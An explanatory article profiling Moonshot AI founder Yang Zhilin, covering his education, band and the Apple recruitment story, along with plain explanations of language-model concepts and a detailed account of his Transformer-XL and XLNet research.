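# Yang Zhilin, founder of Moonshot AI, and the company's path to Kimi K3

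## Moonshot AI, the Kimi models and the terms needed to follow them

Yang Zhilin (杨植麟), born in the southern Chinese city of Shantou in November 1992, is a computer scientist and the chief executive of Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that he and former fellow students started in early 2023. The company develops the Kimi large language models (programs that write text by predicting it piece by piece) and a chatbot of the same name. Its Chinese name, 月之暗面, means "dark side of the moon" and comes from Yang's favourite Pink Floyd album. Software developers abroad already used Kimi models for their low price, but the models became more widely known on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. It was the largest model yet whose weights (the numbers inside the model) a company had offered for anyone to download, and its test results came close to those of the best American models. The next day,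 President Xi Jinping opened China's World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026), news of K3 seemed to deepen a sell-off in semiconductor shares that was already under way.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on 23 October 2026. Willison (2026) reported that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing company Artificial Analysis had given it 55 points, then second only to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which had 58. TechNode (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* that the weights appeared in early November on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

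### How a language model works

A language model is a very large formula, and training adjusts the numbers in it, which are called parameters or weights. The formula for a straight line, y = ax + b, has two parameters, a and b. Fitting the line to a set of points means finding the values of a and b that bring it closest to them. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, though a smaller model with better training can outperform a larger one.

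A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. A model might split "unhappiness" into "un", "happi" and "ness", while "the" takes a single token. To write, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once, including its own answer. A model with an 8,000-token window cannot process a whole 10,000-token contract at once, so someone has to cut or summarise it first. K3's window holds one million tokens, according to Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026).

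Attention is the operation by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes the current one. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It scores each token so far by comparing that token's key with the current token's query, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and blends the values in those proportions. For example, in "The drummer dropped the sticks because he was tired", the scores at "he" might be 2 for "drummer", 1 for "sticks" and 0 for "dropped", ignoring the other words. The usual conversion, called softmax, raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This gives shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so most of what the model takes from these three words at "he" comes from "drummer". A real model does this many times for each token, in successive layers.

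The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text gets longer, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows in proportion to the text, so a text of one million tokens needs a cache a thousand times as large as a text of one thousand. The amount of computation grows faster, because the model compares each new token with all those before it. A text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons in total. Long documents therefore take a lot of memory and computation, which is why Moonshot has put so much work into more efficient forms of attention.

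A mixture of experts saves work in another part of the model by sending each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to those with the highest scores. If a model has eight experts of one billion parameters each and the router picks two, the experts hold 8 billion parameters in total, but each token uses only 2 billion of them. The parameters a model uses for one token are its active parameters, which also include those in the parts every token passes through, such as attention. The amount of computation per token depends mainly on the active parameters, while memory depends on the total, since the next token may need any of the experts. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time.

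### From training to use

In pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns some probability to "Paris", and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. Moonshot pre-trained Kimi K2, K3's predecessor, on 15.5 trillion tokens. After pre-training, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, because it may respond to an exam question by writing another one. Post-training prepares it for tasks and conversation, for instance by training it on thousands of questions paired with good answers.

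Reinforcement learning, which developers mostly use in post-training, rewards a model for outputs or actions that succeed. For example, if a model writes eight solutions to a programming exercise and three pass an automatic test, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make solutions like those three more likely. The method works without human-written solutions but needs a reliable way to check the model's output, so it has worked best in mathematics and programming.

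An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal (a window for typing commands). An agent repairing a website might open the files, change a line, load the page, read the error message and try again. Such work can take a long time. Moonshot AI describes a 48-hour run in which K3, without human help, designed a small chip and tested it in simulation.

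Open weights are model parameters that a developer publishes for others to download and run, under a licence that may set conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access over the internet. With open weights, a company can build on a model without relying on its developer to run it. In March 2026, for example, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor acknowledged that its Composer 2 agent ran on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

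Newspapers usually call models with downloadable weights "open source", though the term properly covers more. Open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild it, and the equivalent for a language model would include the training programs and a full account of the training data. With only the weights, a user can run a model and train it further but cannot reproduce the original training. Not everyone who downloads K3 can run it, either. Moonshot released the weights at four bits per parameter, which takes up roughly 1.4 terabytes, and recommends a system of at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run such models.

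Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A developer might give a large model 100,000 mathematics problems, collect its worked solutions and train a small model to reproduce them. Making cheaper versions of one's own models this way is uncontroversial, but training on a competitor's outputs is disputed. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of illicitly distilling its Claude models, and Beijing calls such charges "groundless" (O'Brien, 2026, *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own*, Associated Press).

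### The six tigers and DeepSeek

The Chinese press counts Moonshot among the "six little tigers" (or "six tigers") of large models, along with Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), MiniMax, Baichuan, 01.AI and StepFun. The label dates from 2023 and 2024, when Chinese companies released so many language models that people spoke of a "war of a hundred models". All six were valued at more than $1 billion by early 2024. As a student, Yang worked in the laboratory of Tang Jie, who later co-founded Z.ai, according to the profile of Yang in Caixin Global (2026).

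DeepSeek, the Chinese rival best known abroad, is not one of the six. The model it released in early 2025 shook stock markets and, according to Caixin Global, led Moonshot to cut its advertising and concentrate on building a stronger model. Since then, no Chinese company has held the lead for long. By Gordon's account, the lead passed in 2026 from DeepSeek, with V4 in April, to Z.ai, with GLM-5.2 in June, and then to Moonshot, with Kimi K3 in July. Large technology groups also build models, including Alibaba and the food-delivery company Meituan, both of which are investors in Moonshot.

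### What the record rests on

Yang rarely gives interviews and has no public social-media account. The best evidence for how the models are designed is Moonshot's own research papers, technical reports and announcements. These are first-hand, but the company chose which tests to show and ran many of them itself. Newspapers have sometimes made the results sound better than the company did. Gordon writes that K3, by Moonshot's account, "substantially outperformed" OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the announcement, Moonshot uses those words about a single exercise, tuning low-level code for graphics chips, and ranks K3 behind GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

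A few interviews with Yang are available in translation. Tech Buzz China (2026), which profiles Chinese AI researchers, quotes one in which he explains why it was time for products that ordinary people could use: "Hitting 100 million users was a clear signal." Most of what is known about his years in the United States comes from his former doctoral adviser, Ruslan Salakhutdinov of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, who posted about him on X after K3 appeared. Salakhutdinov is also the source for the story that Apple tried to hire Yang, which other outlets then repeated, including InternetUA in *Китайський ШІ-тигр. Хто такий Ян Чжилінь* (2026). Salakhutdinov was directing AI research at Apple while he supervised Yang, so he was well placed to know, though he was writing years later and as a proud former teacher.

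The press profiles disagree on basic facts. MoneyWeek's *Yang Zhilin* says he finished his doctorate in 2015, whereas O'Brien gives 2019. The later date must be right, since Yang finished his first degree in 2015 and spent four years on the doctorate. The National (2026) gave his age as 34 in July 2026, four months before he turned 34. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) calls him a former Tsinghua professor, but the fuller profiles describe him only as a student there.

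Moonshot's founding date and co-founders are harder to settle. Most accounts date the founding to March 2023, but Tech Buzz China gives April. Caixin Global names Zhou Xinyu and Zhang Yutao as Yang's co-founders, while other accounts list Zhou and Wu Yuxin. Caixin's profile is the most detailed, but its English digest is labelled "AI generated, for reference only", so details found only there deserve some caution.

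Reports about Moonshot's finances tend to be second-hand. Many come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, and other outlets then repeat them. *月之暗面完成IPO前融资 估值500亿美元 拟明年第一季度香港上市* (2026), from the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), is one example. Moonshot's application to list its shares in Hong Kong should eventually make audited figures public, but the company filed it confidentially, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, which relayed a report from the Chinese outlet LatePost.

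### Timeline to December 2026

- 2011: Yang enters Tsinghua University in Beijing.
- 2015: He graduates first in his class in computer science and moves to Carnegie Mellon.
- 2019: He completes his doctorate.
- March 2023: Yang and his co-founders start Moonshot AI.
- October 2023: Moonshot launches the Kimi chatbot.
- February 2024: Alibaba leads a funding round of about $1 billion.
- July 2025: Moonshot releases Kimi K2, with one trillion parameters and open weights.
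- January 2026: Kimi K2.5 adds the ability to process images and video.
- February 2026: Anthropic accuses Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of illicit distillation.
- 16 July 2026: Moonshot announces Kimi K3 (17 July in Beijing).
- September 2026: LatePost reports the confidential application for a Hong Kong listing.
- 6 October 2026: Bloomberg reports a last private funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion, with the listing planned for early 2027.
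- 23 October 2026: Moonshot launches Kimi K3.1 Pro, and its weights follow in early November.

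## Yang's education, his rock band and the approach from Apple

Yang went to Jinshan Middle School in Shantou, and by Caixin Global's account he nearly chose the humanities. The school then picked him for its informatics training class, though he had never programmed before. Informatics is an olympiad subject in which pupils write programs to solve problems within a time limit. According to China News Service's *让马斯克拿不准，让黄仁勋和美国政府唱反调，月之暗面的杨植麟到底是谁？* (2026), he won a first prize in the Guangdong division of the contest, which earned him a place at Tsinghua University in Beijing. MoneyWeek, which calls him a "teen coding prodigy", mentions only the national olympiad.

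He still kept taking exams. He passed Tsinghua's own selection test, then took the gaokao, the national university entrance exam, and scored 667, the highest mark among science candidates in Shantou. China News Service counts this as getting into Tsinghua three times.

Tsinghua admitted him to its department of thermal engineering in 2011, and he moved to computer science in his second year. (Caixin Global's machine-made digest says he studied "thermodynamics", probably a translation error.) Caixin Global and China News Service trace the change to a Haruki Murakami novel with a programmer in it. Yang liked the idea of "writing code late at night and turning technology into something real". MoneyWeek attributes the Murakami story only to "some reports".

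In his new department, Yang joined Tang Jie's laboratory, the Knowledge Engineering Group, whose technology became the basis of Z.ai in 2019. Caixin Global reports that he got full marks in every programming course. In 2014 Tang recommended him for Tsinghua's special scholarship and called him "the most talented and exceptional student I've encountered in recent years" (as translated in Liu's July 2026 CNN report, *What is China’s Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*). Yang's first place in the class of 2015 supports that praise. His classmates called him "Yang the genius", according to Techmeme's *A profile of Yang Zhilin, founder of Moonshot AI*, a short item on the *Financial Times* profile. MoneyWeek explains that he earned the name by combining top marks with music.

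At the scholarship hearing, the judges asked Yang about a memorable moment in his research. He said he had been stuck on a paper and solved the problem while walking back to his dormitory with music playing. According to China News Service, the audience laughed in envy.

### Splay

At Tsinghua, Yang formed a rock band called Splay, in which he played the drums and wrote songs. Zhou Xinyu, who later co-founded Moonshot, played guitar. Sing Tao Daily's *月之暗面創辦人楊植麟背景曝光* (2026) describes Yang as the lead singer, but Caixin Global and MoneyWeek say he played the drums.

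The band took its name from the splay tree, a kind of binary search tree, which stores data so that a program can find it quickly. Each item has at most two branches below it, with smaller items on the left and larger ones on the right, so a search starts at the top and goes left or right after each comparison. Unlike an ordinary binary search tree, a splay tree then moves the item just found to the top through a series of small rearrangements, called rotations, that keep the items in order.

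Suppose 3 is at the top, with 2 below it on the left and 1 below 2. Finding 1 takes three comparisons. The tree then moves 1 to the top, with 2 below it on the right and 3 below 2, so a second search for 1 takes only one comparison. Frequently used items therefore stay near the top. A single search can still be slow, but over a long run of searches, the average number of comparisons per search grows only with the logarithm of the number of items.

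According to Caixin Global, Splay's song "Bleeding" won Tsinghua's award for the best original song in 2014. But the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *清华学霸兼摇滚鼓手！Kimi创始人杨植麟：本科最大遗憾是原创音乐没拿冠军* (2026) that Yang's greatest regret from his undergraduate years was that his original music did not take first place. Both can be true if the song award was not the competition's top prize, or if Yang had another song or another year in mind.

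Yang wrote the lyrics to "Daydream", another Splay song from 2014, in which he imagines taking his company public, counting the money and buying a Lamborghini. Moonshot's meeting rooms are named after rock bands, and The Wire China (2025) reported that one is called Splay.

### Carnegie Mellon, 2015 to 2019

Yang moved to Pittsburgh for his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon straight after his first degree. His adviser, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (*专访杨植麟美国博导*, 1 August 2026) that this was unusual, because most doctoral students arrive with a master's degree or some years of work behind them. Yang still finished in four years instead of the usual six. Salakhutdinov thought he might have been one of the best students at the university at the time.

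Salakhutdinov had studied under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and told the newspaper that he hoped he had passed that tradition on. Unlike Hinton, Yang worked almost entirely on language, including language understanding, prediction and the detection of sentiment in text. Yang's second adviser was William Cohen, a principal scientist at Google. Transformer-XL and XLNet, two papers from these years, established Yang's reputation as a researcher.

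He also spent time at Google Brain and at Meta's AI laboratory (then Facebook AI Research), though accounts differ on when. Hu Xijin (2026), in *美国“痛失”杨植麟，这是历史性风向标*, places both stints after graduation, and The Wire China writes that Yang "later" worked at the two companies. National Business Daily and Caixin Global describe them as internships during the doctorate, which is more plausible because Yang returned to China the year he graduated. On his own website, according to The National, Yang says only that he worked at both companies briefly.

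The National also learned from Carnegie Mellon that Yang received his doctorate in language and information technology in 2019. In July 2026, Salakhutdinov reposted his 2019 message congratulating Yang on defending his thesis after only four years.

Salakhutdinov's recollections also cast doubt on ChinaTechNews's claim that Yang was a Tsinghua professor. He recalled that Yang, shortly before leaving Pittsburgh, described university teaching as something he could go back to if his company failed. Tang Jie was the Tsinghua professor, and the site may have confused the two men.

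### Did he turn down Apple?

When K3 appeared, many reports said Yang had turned down a job at Apple. Those that name a source cite Salakhutdinov. In *Apple Just Hired This Artificial Intelligence Expert*, Vanian (2016) reported that October that Salakhutdinov was joining Apple as director of AI research and keeping his post at Carnegie Mellon, so he held both jobs for most of Yang's doctorate.

In September 2025, well before K3, Salakhutdinov told The Wire China that Apple had tried to recruit Yang after his doctoral studies, and that Yang could also have gone to Stanford or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as a postdoctoral researcher. Apple did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. The early date makes the story more credible, because Moonshot was much less well known then and Salakhutdinov had less reason to embellish.

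In July 2026 Salakhutdinov returned to the subject on X, writing that Yang had had several opportunities at American technology companies, including Apple, which has an office in Beijing, according to Combs's *Moonshot AI's Zhilin Yang had job offer from Apple, former professor says*. The headline includes the words "job offer", but nothing Combs quotes from Salakhutdinov amounts to one. Liu also wrote of a job offer, and said it came from a senior executive who reported directly to Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive.

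Caixin Global describes Apple's approach to Yang as "attempts to recruit him", including for a position in its China operation. Zijing Wu, the *Financial Times*' Asia technology correspondent, writes that "Apple wanted him" in a commentary reprinted by The Straits Times as *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). Later in the piece, in the Chinese version published as *美国培养、中国创业？* (2026), she writes that an Apple executive offered Yang a post in the Beijing office.

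Salakhutdinov gave the fullest account of Apple's approach in the interview with National Business Daily. He was working at Apple when the XLNet paper came out. XLNet, which Yang had developed with researchers at Google, had just set new records on several standard tests. An Apple executive asked Salakhutdinov whether Yang would be interested in joining, and he replied that Yang had decided to go back to China and start a company. The executive said that Apple had an office in Beijing and that Yang could get in touch at any time. Salakhutdinov said there would have been no obstacle if Yang had wanted to join.

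Salakhutdinov describes an enquiry through a go-between, followed by an open invitation. A firm offer would have named a job and its terms and gone to Yang himself. Salakhutdinov mentions no title, salary, interview or letter, and he says the executive spoke to him rather than to Yang. He also says that Yang, unlike most new PhDs, never searched for a job. 凤凰网's *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026), which retells a Bloomberg article, describes much the same exchange, in which the executive heard that Yang was going back to China and said that the Beijing office would be fine.

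Apple did try to recruit Yang, according to his adviser, who personally dealt with the executive. An offer would very probably have followed if Yang had shown interest, but this account doesn't establish that he "turned down a job offer". Apple may also have approached Yang directly without his adviser knowing the details.

Salakhutdinov did not press Yang to join Apple. He told the newspaper that he had hoped Yang would stay in university research and had asked him to think again because start-ups are so risky. But Yang was already running Recurrent AI, which he and some friends had started in 2016, and he told his adviser that if he did not at least try, "he would regret it for the rest of his life". Caixin Global gives another motive, that Yang thought large technology companies were too slow at turning AI research into products.

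### The argument over immigration

Salakhutdinov's first message on X about K3 simply offered congratulations, but it started an argument. One person replied by asking why Yang had not stayed in America, which China News Service took as the mood of American AI circles. Some people criticised Yang for building his company in China. Others blamed tighter immigration rules under President Donald Trump, and some in Silicon Valley called for US permanent residence for everyone who earns a doctorate in AI.

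Yang left in 2019, during Trump's first term, so the rules at that time might have driven him out, but those of 2026 cannot have. Much of the argument concerned the H-1B, the main American work visa for graduates. An employer has to apply for it, and the government holds a lottery because there are more applicants than places.

Salakhutdinov answered that there was "a lot of confusion and misinformation" about Yang's visa and his reasons for leaving. He wrote that Yang left because he "was quite determined to go back and build a start-up", and that many of his other foreign students stay in the United States. In the same answer, as Combs reports it, he acknowledged that immigration in America can be "quite intimidating and uncertain" for foreign graduates in general, even for the very best new PhDs.

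Wu also considers it incomplete to say that immigration policy drove Yang out, since he had several ways to stay. She does fault the American system for building its visas around employment. A graduate who joins Apple has an employer to apply for him, while one who wants to found a company has a harder time getting a visa. This could have mattered to Yang if he had wanted to start a company in America, but Recurrent AI already existed, and Salakhutdinov remembers him wanting to go home and run it.

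Yang gave his own reasons in a 2024 interview with Chinese state media, which Liu quotes. He cited the size of the opportunity in AI and the conditions for AI start-ups in China, including "government and venture-capital support" and decades of progress in education. A state outlet would have welcomed both praise for government support and a complaint about American visas, but Yang made no such complaint in the words Liu quotes.

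In China the episode became a story of national success. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run *Global Times*, wrote that Yang's career would mark a historic turn in the movement of talent between China and the United States. He conceded that DeepSeek's success in 2025 had not stopped young Chinese researchers from leaving for American laboratories. 凤凰网 cites education ministry figures showing that 570,600 Chinese students went abroad in 2025 and 535,600 came back, but these figures cover all subjects and countries.

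Wu cites evidence closer to the field, a Hoover Institution study of 356 researchers behind DeepSeek's main models. It found that 53.5 per cent had never studied or worked outside China, so a green card for every new PhD graduate would not have reached them. Of those with American experience, 70 per cent had gone back to China. Because the study looked only at a Chinese company's staff, it was bound to find many who had returned, and it cannot show how often Chinese graduates in general return, as Yang did.

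## Yang's doctoral research: Transformer-XL and XLNet

Yang became known for two papers from the first half of 2019, the last year of his doctorate. Transformer-XL lets a language model use text from much further back than earlier models could. XLNet builds on it and trains a model to use the words on both sides of a gap.

### The problem of 2018

Most language models of the time were either recurrent networks or transformers. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. The summary loses detail as the network reads on, and Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues found in 2018 that a common type of recurrent network used only about 200 words of context on average. A transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can use attention to compare two tokens directly however far apart they are.

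In practice, transformers benefited little from this advantage because long texts need too many comparisons. Developers therefore cut the training text into fixed-length blocks and trained the model on each block separately. Rami Al-Rfou and colleagues, whose transformer held the records for predicting text character by character, used blocks of a few hundred characters.

*Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) described two drawbacks of this method. A model could not learn any connection longer than a block, and it had no context at the start of one. If a block ended with "The drummer picked up his" and the next began with "sticks", the model had to predict "sticks" without the words before it. Testing was also slow, because Al-Rfou's method gave each prediction as much context as possible by moving the block along a single character and recomputing everything in it.

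### Storing the previous segment

Transformer-XL ("XL" means "extra long") still divides the text into segments, but it keeps the results from one segment for use in the next. At each layer, a transformer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Transformer-XL processes the first segment and stores all its hidden states. In the second segment, each layer computes queries only for the new tokens, but keys and values for both the stored and new tokens. The model can therefore use the whole first segment when it processes the first word of the second.

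The stored states stay fixed during training. The training program uses errors in the current segment to adjust the parameters, but it does not trace those errors back through the computation of the previous segment. This saves a great deal of memory, but it also means that training never directly improves what the model stores in one segment for use in the next.

Each layer extends the reach by one segment. In a model with 12 layers and segments of 512 tokens, a token's state at layer 12 draws on the layer-11 states of the previous segment. Those drew on the layer-10 states of the segment before that, and so on down to the tokens themselves. Information can therefore travel across 12 segments, or 12 × 512 = 6,144 tokens, although no single layer attends further back than the previous segment. A transformer trained on separate blocks of 512 tokens cannot learn dependencies longer than 512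 tokens, however many layers it has.

The 6,144 figure is an upper limit, and the context a model uses in practice is much shorter. Dai and colleagues measured it by giving models more and more text until the extra text no longer improved their predictions by a set amount. On the hardest tenth of the examples, Transformer-XL benefited from about 900 words of context, and the best recurrent network from 500. In a separate comparison of smaller models, Transformer-XL benefited from 700 words and an ordinary transformer from 128. The ordinary transformer had trained on blocks of about that length, so it was unlikely to do better.

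Transformer-XL links neighbouring segments but keeps full attention within its reach, so storing segments does not reduce the computation that attention requires. The survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) therefore treats this technique as separate from methods that skip some of the comparisons between tokens.

### Distances instead of positions

Reusing old states caused a problem with word order. Attention alone does not account for order, so the original transformer adds a code for each token's position in the block. *Transformer-XL*, a post on Google's research blog (Yang and Le, 2019), gives an example with segments of four tokens. Both the old and new segments have positions 0, 1, 2, 3, so the combined sequence runs 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3. The model cannot tell the two tokens at position 2 apart.

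Transformer-XL instead encodes how far apart two tokens are. It computes the attention score between the current token and an earlier one as a sum of four terms:

score = q·k + q·r + u·k + v·r

Here q is the current token's query, and k is the earlier token's key, computed from that token's content alone. The list r is a second key, computed only from the distance between the two tokens. The lists u and v are learned in training and are the same for every current token. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

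- q·k measures how well the content of the two tokens matches. A pronoun such as "he" might score highly with a noun for a person.
- q·r lets the current token favour certain distances. An adverb might give more weight to the word just before it.
- u·k favours some earlier tokens whatever the current token is, for instance names over articles.
- v·r favours some distances whatever the tokens are, usually the shorter ones.

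In the sentence "The drummer dropped the sticks because he was tired", "he" comes five tokens after "drummer". The four terms might be 1.4, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, which add up to a score of 2.

The original transformer's score can also be expanded into four terms, but they contain the absolute positions of both tokens. Dai and colleagues replaced the earlier token's position with the distance between the tokens, and the current token's position with u and v. They computed the distance codes from a fixed wave pattern, which can be extended to distances not seen in training. On one test, they trained with an attention length of 384 tokens and raised it to 1,600 after training.

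Both parts of the design improved the model's predictions. In a smaller version of the model, perplexity on a test of long articles was 26.8 with both parts, 27.9 when an earlier method of encoding distances replaced the new one, and 29.0 without the stored segments. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

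### Results and speed

That test, WikiText-103, has 103 million training tokens from 28,000 Wikipedia articles, which average 3,600 tokens each. The full-sized Transformer-XL lowered the best perplexity from 20.5 to 18.3. It had 257 million parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 11,000 times as many.

Researchers score models on enwik8, a dataset of 100 million bytes of raw Wikipedia text, by the average number of bits needed to encode each character, where fewer is better. Transformer-XL scored 0.99, against a previous best of 1.06, and was the first model to get below 1 on a widely used test of this kind. A 12-layer version matched the previous record, set by a 64-layer transformer, with only 17 per cent as many parameters.

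Transformer-XL was also up to 1,874 times as fast as Al-Rfou's model in testing, at an attention length of 3,800. At a length of 800, it was 363 times as fast. It was faster because the older model recomputed the whole block for every character, while Transformer-XL reused its stored states.

Storing the previous segment also helped on the One Billion Word test, where the sentences are shuffled, so there is no useful long-range context. It lowered perplexity from 27.1 to 25.2, which Dai and colleagues attributed to the context it gives the first words of each segment.

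### XLNet: predicting in shuffled orders

Yang and Le ended their post by hoping that Transformer-XL would improve pre-training methods such as BERT. BERT, a model Google had released in 2018, was then the standard starting point for systems that classify texts or answer questions about them. In pre-training, it receives a passage with about 15 per cent of the tokens hidden behind a mask symbol and learns to restore them from the words on both sides, rather than writing from left to right.

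A model that reads from left to right can't use the words that come after the one it is processing. *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the sentence "Thom Yorke is the singer of Radiohead". A left-to-right model computes its hidden states for "Thom Yorke" before it reaches "Radiohead", so those states don't mark the name as the answer to "Who is the singer of Radiohead?"

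BERT has weaknesses of its own. The mask symbol never appears in real use, so the model's training text differs from the text it will later work with. It also predicts each hidden token separately. If it has to restore the first two words of "New York is a city", it learns from these predictions that each word fits, but not that the two belong together, so it could combine "Los" with "York".

XLNet predicts one token at a time, as a left-to-right model does, but in an order drawn at random. The words keep their places in the sentence, and only the order of prediction changes. Take the sentence "Bands hire loud drummers" and the order 3, 2, 4, 1:

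1. The model predicts "loud" in place 3 with no other words to go on.
2. It predicts "hire" in place 2, given "loud".
3. It predicts "drummers" in place 4, given "loud" and "hire".
4. It predicts "Bands" in place 1, given the other three words.

In normal reading order, the model would have to predict "Bands" with no context, but here it uses all the words to the right. Four words have 24 possible orders, and by training on many of them, the model learns to predict each word using context from both sides.

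Let w₁ be the word that comes first in the drawn order, w₂ the next, and so on. For four words, training tries to make the following sum as large as possible, on average over all orders:

log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + log p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + log p(w₄ | w₁, w₂, w₃)

The vertical bar means "given", and each probability also depends on the words' positions. Adding the logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, which gives the probability of the whole sentence. Unlike BERT's objective, this one does not treat the predicted words as independent. If "New" comes before "York" in the order, the model can use "New" to predict "York".

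Training was slow when the model predicted every word, because the first words in an order have little context. Yang and colleagues therefore had it predict only about the last sixth of the words in each order.

### Why XLNet needs two streams of attention

A left-to-right model always predicts the word after the last one it read. With shuffled orders, the next word to predict could be in any place not yet read. After "loud" in place 3, one order might continue with place 2 and another with place 4. An ordinary transformer would compute the same probabilities for both, since it has read the same word and has no information about which place comes next.

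The model therefore needs a hidden state that includes the position of the word to be predicted. This state must not contain the word itself, or it would give away the answer. But later predictions do need the word, so a single hidden state cannot meet both requirements.

XLNet solves this by computing two states for each token. The content stream includes the word and its position, as in an ordinary transformer. The query stream includes only the position and information from words earlier in the order, and the model uses this stream to make its predictions. Both streams use the same parameters. Developers drop the query stream after pre-training and use the rest as a normal transformer, so the second stream adds computation only during pre-training.

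### How much of the gain came from the method

Yang and colleagues reported that XLNet beat BERT on 20 tasks. To separate the effect of the method from that of more data, they trained one version on the same books and Wikipedia articles as BERT, with nearly the same settings. On RACE, a set of English exam questions for Chinese school pupils, this version answered 77.4 per cent correctly, against 75.1 for the best of three versions of BERT. On SQuAD 2.0, where a model must find the answer in a passage or recognise that there is none, its F1 score was 87.8, against 85.5. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

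Shuffled orders account for only part of this lead. In tests with smaller models, BERT scored 76.3 on SQuAD 2.0, Transformer-XL with BERT's masking objective scored 79.6, and XLNet scored 81.3, so about two thirds of the improvement came without changing the order of prediction. Shuffled orders accounted for a larger share of the improvement on RACE, where the three models scored 64.3, 65.0 and 66.7 respectively.

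In July 2019, a month after XLNet appeared, researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington reported in *RoBERTa* that Google had stopped training BERT far too early (Liu, Ott et al., 2019). They kept BERT's design and masking objective but trained it for longer, on more text and in larger batches. They also dropped a side task in which BERT guesses whether two passages belong together. The table combines their figures with those from the revised XLNet paper. All the models are about the same size, and the number of sequences is the batch size multiplied by the training steps.

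| Model | Training text | Sequences processed | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 13 GB | 0.26 billion | 81.8 |
| XLNet, same text as BERT | 13 GB | 0.26 billion | 87.8 |
| RoBERTa, nearly the same text | 16 GB | 0.8 billion | 87.3 |
| XLNet, first full version | 126 GB | 1.0 billion | 88.8 |
| RoBERTa, full version | 160 GB | 4.1 billion | 89.4 |
| XLNet, revised full version | 158 GB | 4.1 billion | 90.6 |

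The revised XLNet scores 8.8 points higher than the original BERT. RoBERTa achieved 7.6 of those points with BERT's objective, so most of the gain did not depend on Yang and Dai's ideas. Liu and colleagues wrote that their results "raise questions about the source of recently reported improvements".

XLNet's method still had some value. On the small collection of text, RoBERTa needed about three times as many sequences to come close to XLNet's score. When Yang and colleagues retrained XLNet with RoBERTa's settings, it moved ahead again, scoring 85.4 per cent on RACE to RoBERTa's 83.2, though it was level or slightly behind on a few other tasks. Liu and colleagues had conceded that rival methods might improve with more tuning.

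### What later models kept

Researchers kept building on Transformer-XL for several years. *Adaptive Semiparametric Language Models* (2021) used it as a short-term memory but noted that the extra context is still "local", since it is only the text just before the current segment. *Relational Memory Augmented Language Models* (2022) also built on it.

Today's large models have mostly dropped Transformer-XL's stored segments and four-term score. They train directly on much longer sequences and generate text using a key-value cache, which does not come from Transformer-XL. Many still encode distance, but with rotary encodings, a later and simpler method in which the score also depends on how far apart two tokens are. Kimi K3's Kimi Delta Attention, like Transformer-XL, carries a state forward through the text, but in a different way.

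Little of XLNet's training method is still in use. The models behind today's chatbots predict from left to right, which suits generating text, and they don't use shuffled orders or a second stream. RoBERTa's finding that more text and longer training improve results has had far more influence.

### Who did what

Yang shared first authorship of both papers with Zihang Dai, another doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon. Dai had different supervisors, and his draft thesis, *Improving Deep Generative Modeling with Applications* (2019), lists Jaime Carbonell and Yiming Yang as heads of his committee. They also co-authored both papers, as did Salakhutdinov and Quoc Le of Google.

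Footnotes in Transformer-XL, XLNet and an earlier joint paper from November 2017 state that Yang and Dai contributed equally, but don't specify who did what. The order of their names doesn't show who did more either. They rolled dice to decide it for the 2017 paper, which put Yang first, then listed Dai first on Transformer-XL and Yang first on XLNet. Yang and Le wrote the blog post on Transformer-XL, and the code for that model was published in Yang's GitHub account, "kimiyoung", a username years older than the Kimi chatbot. The code for XLNet was in Dai's account.

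The January 2019 Transformer-XL paper lists Yang under both Carnegie Mellon and Google Brain, which supports the accounts that describe his time at Google as part of his doctorate.

### The softmax bottleneck and HotpotQA

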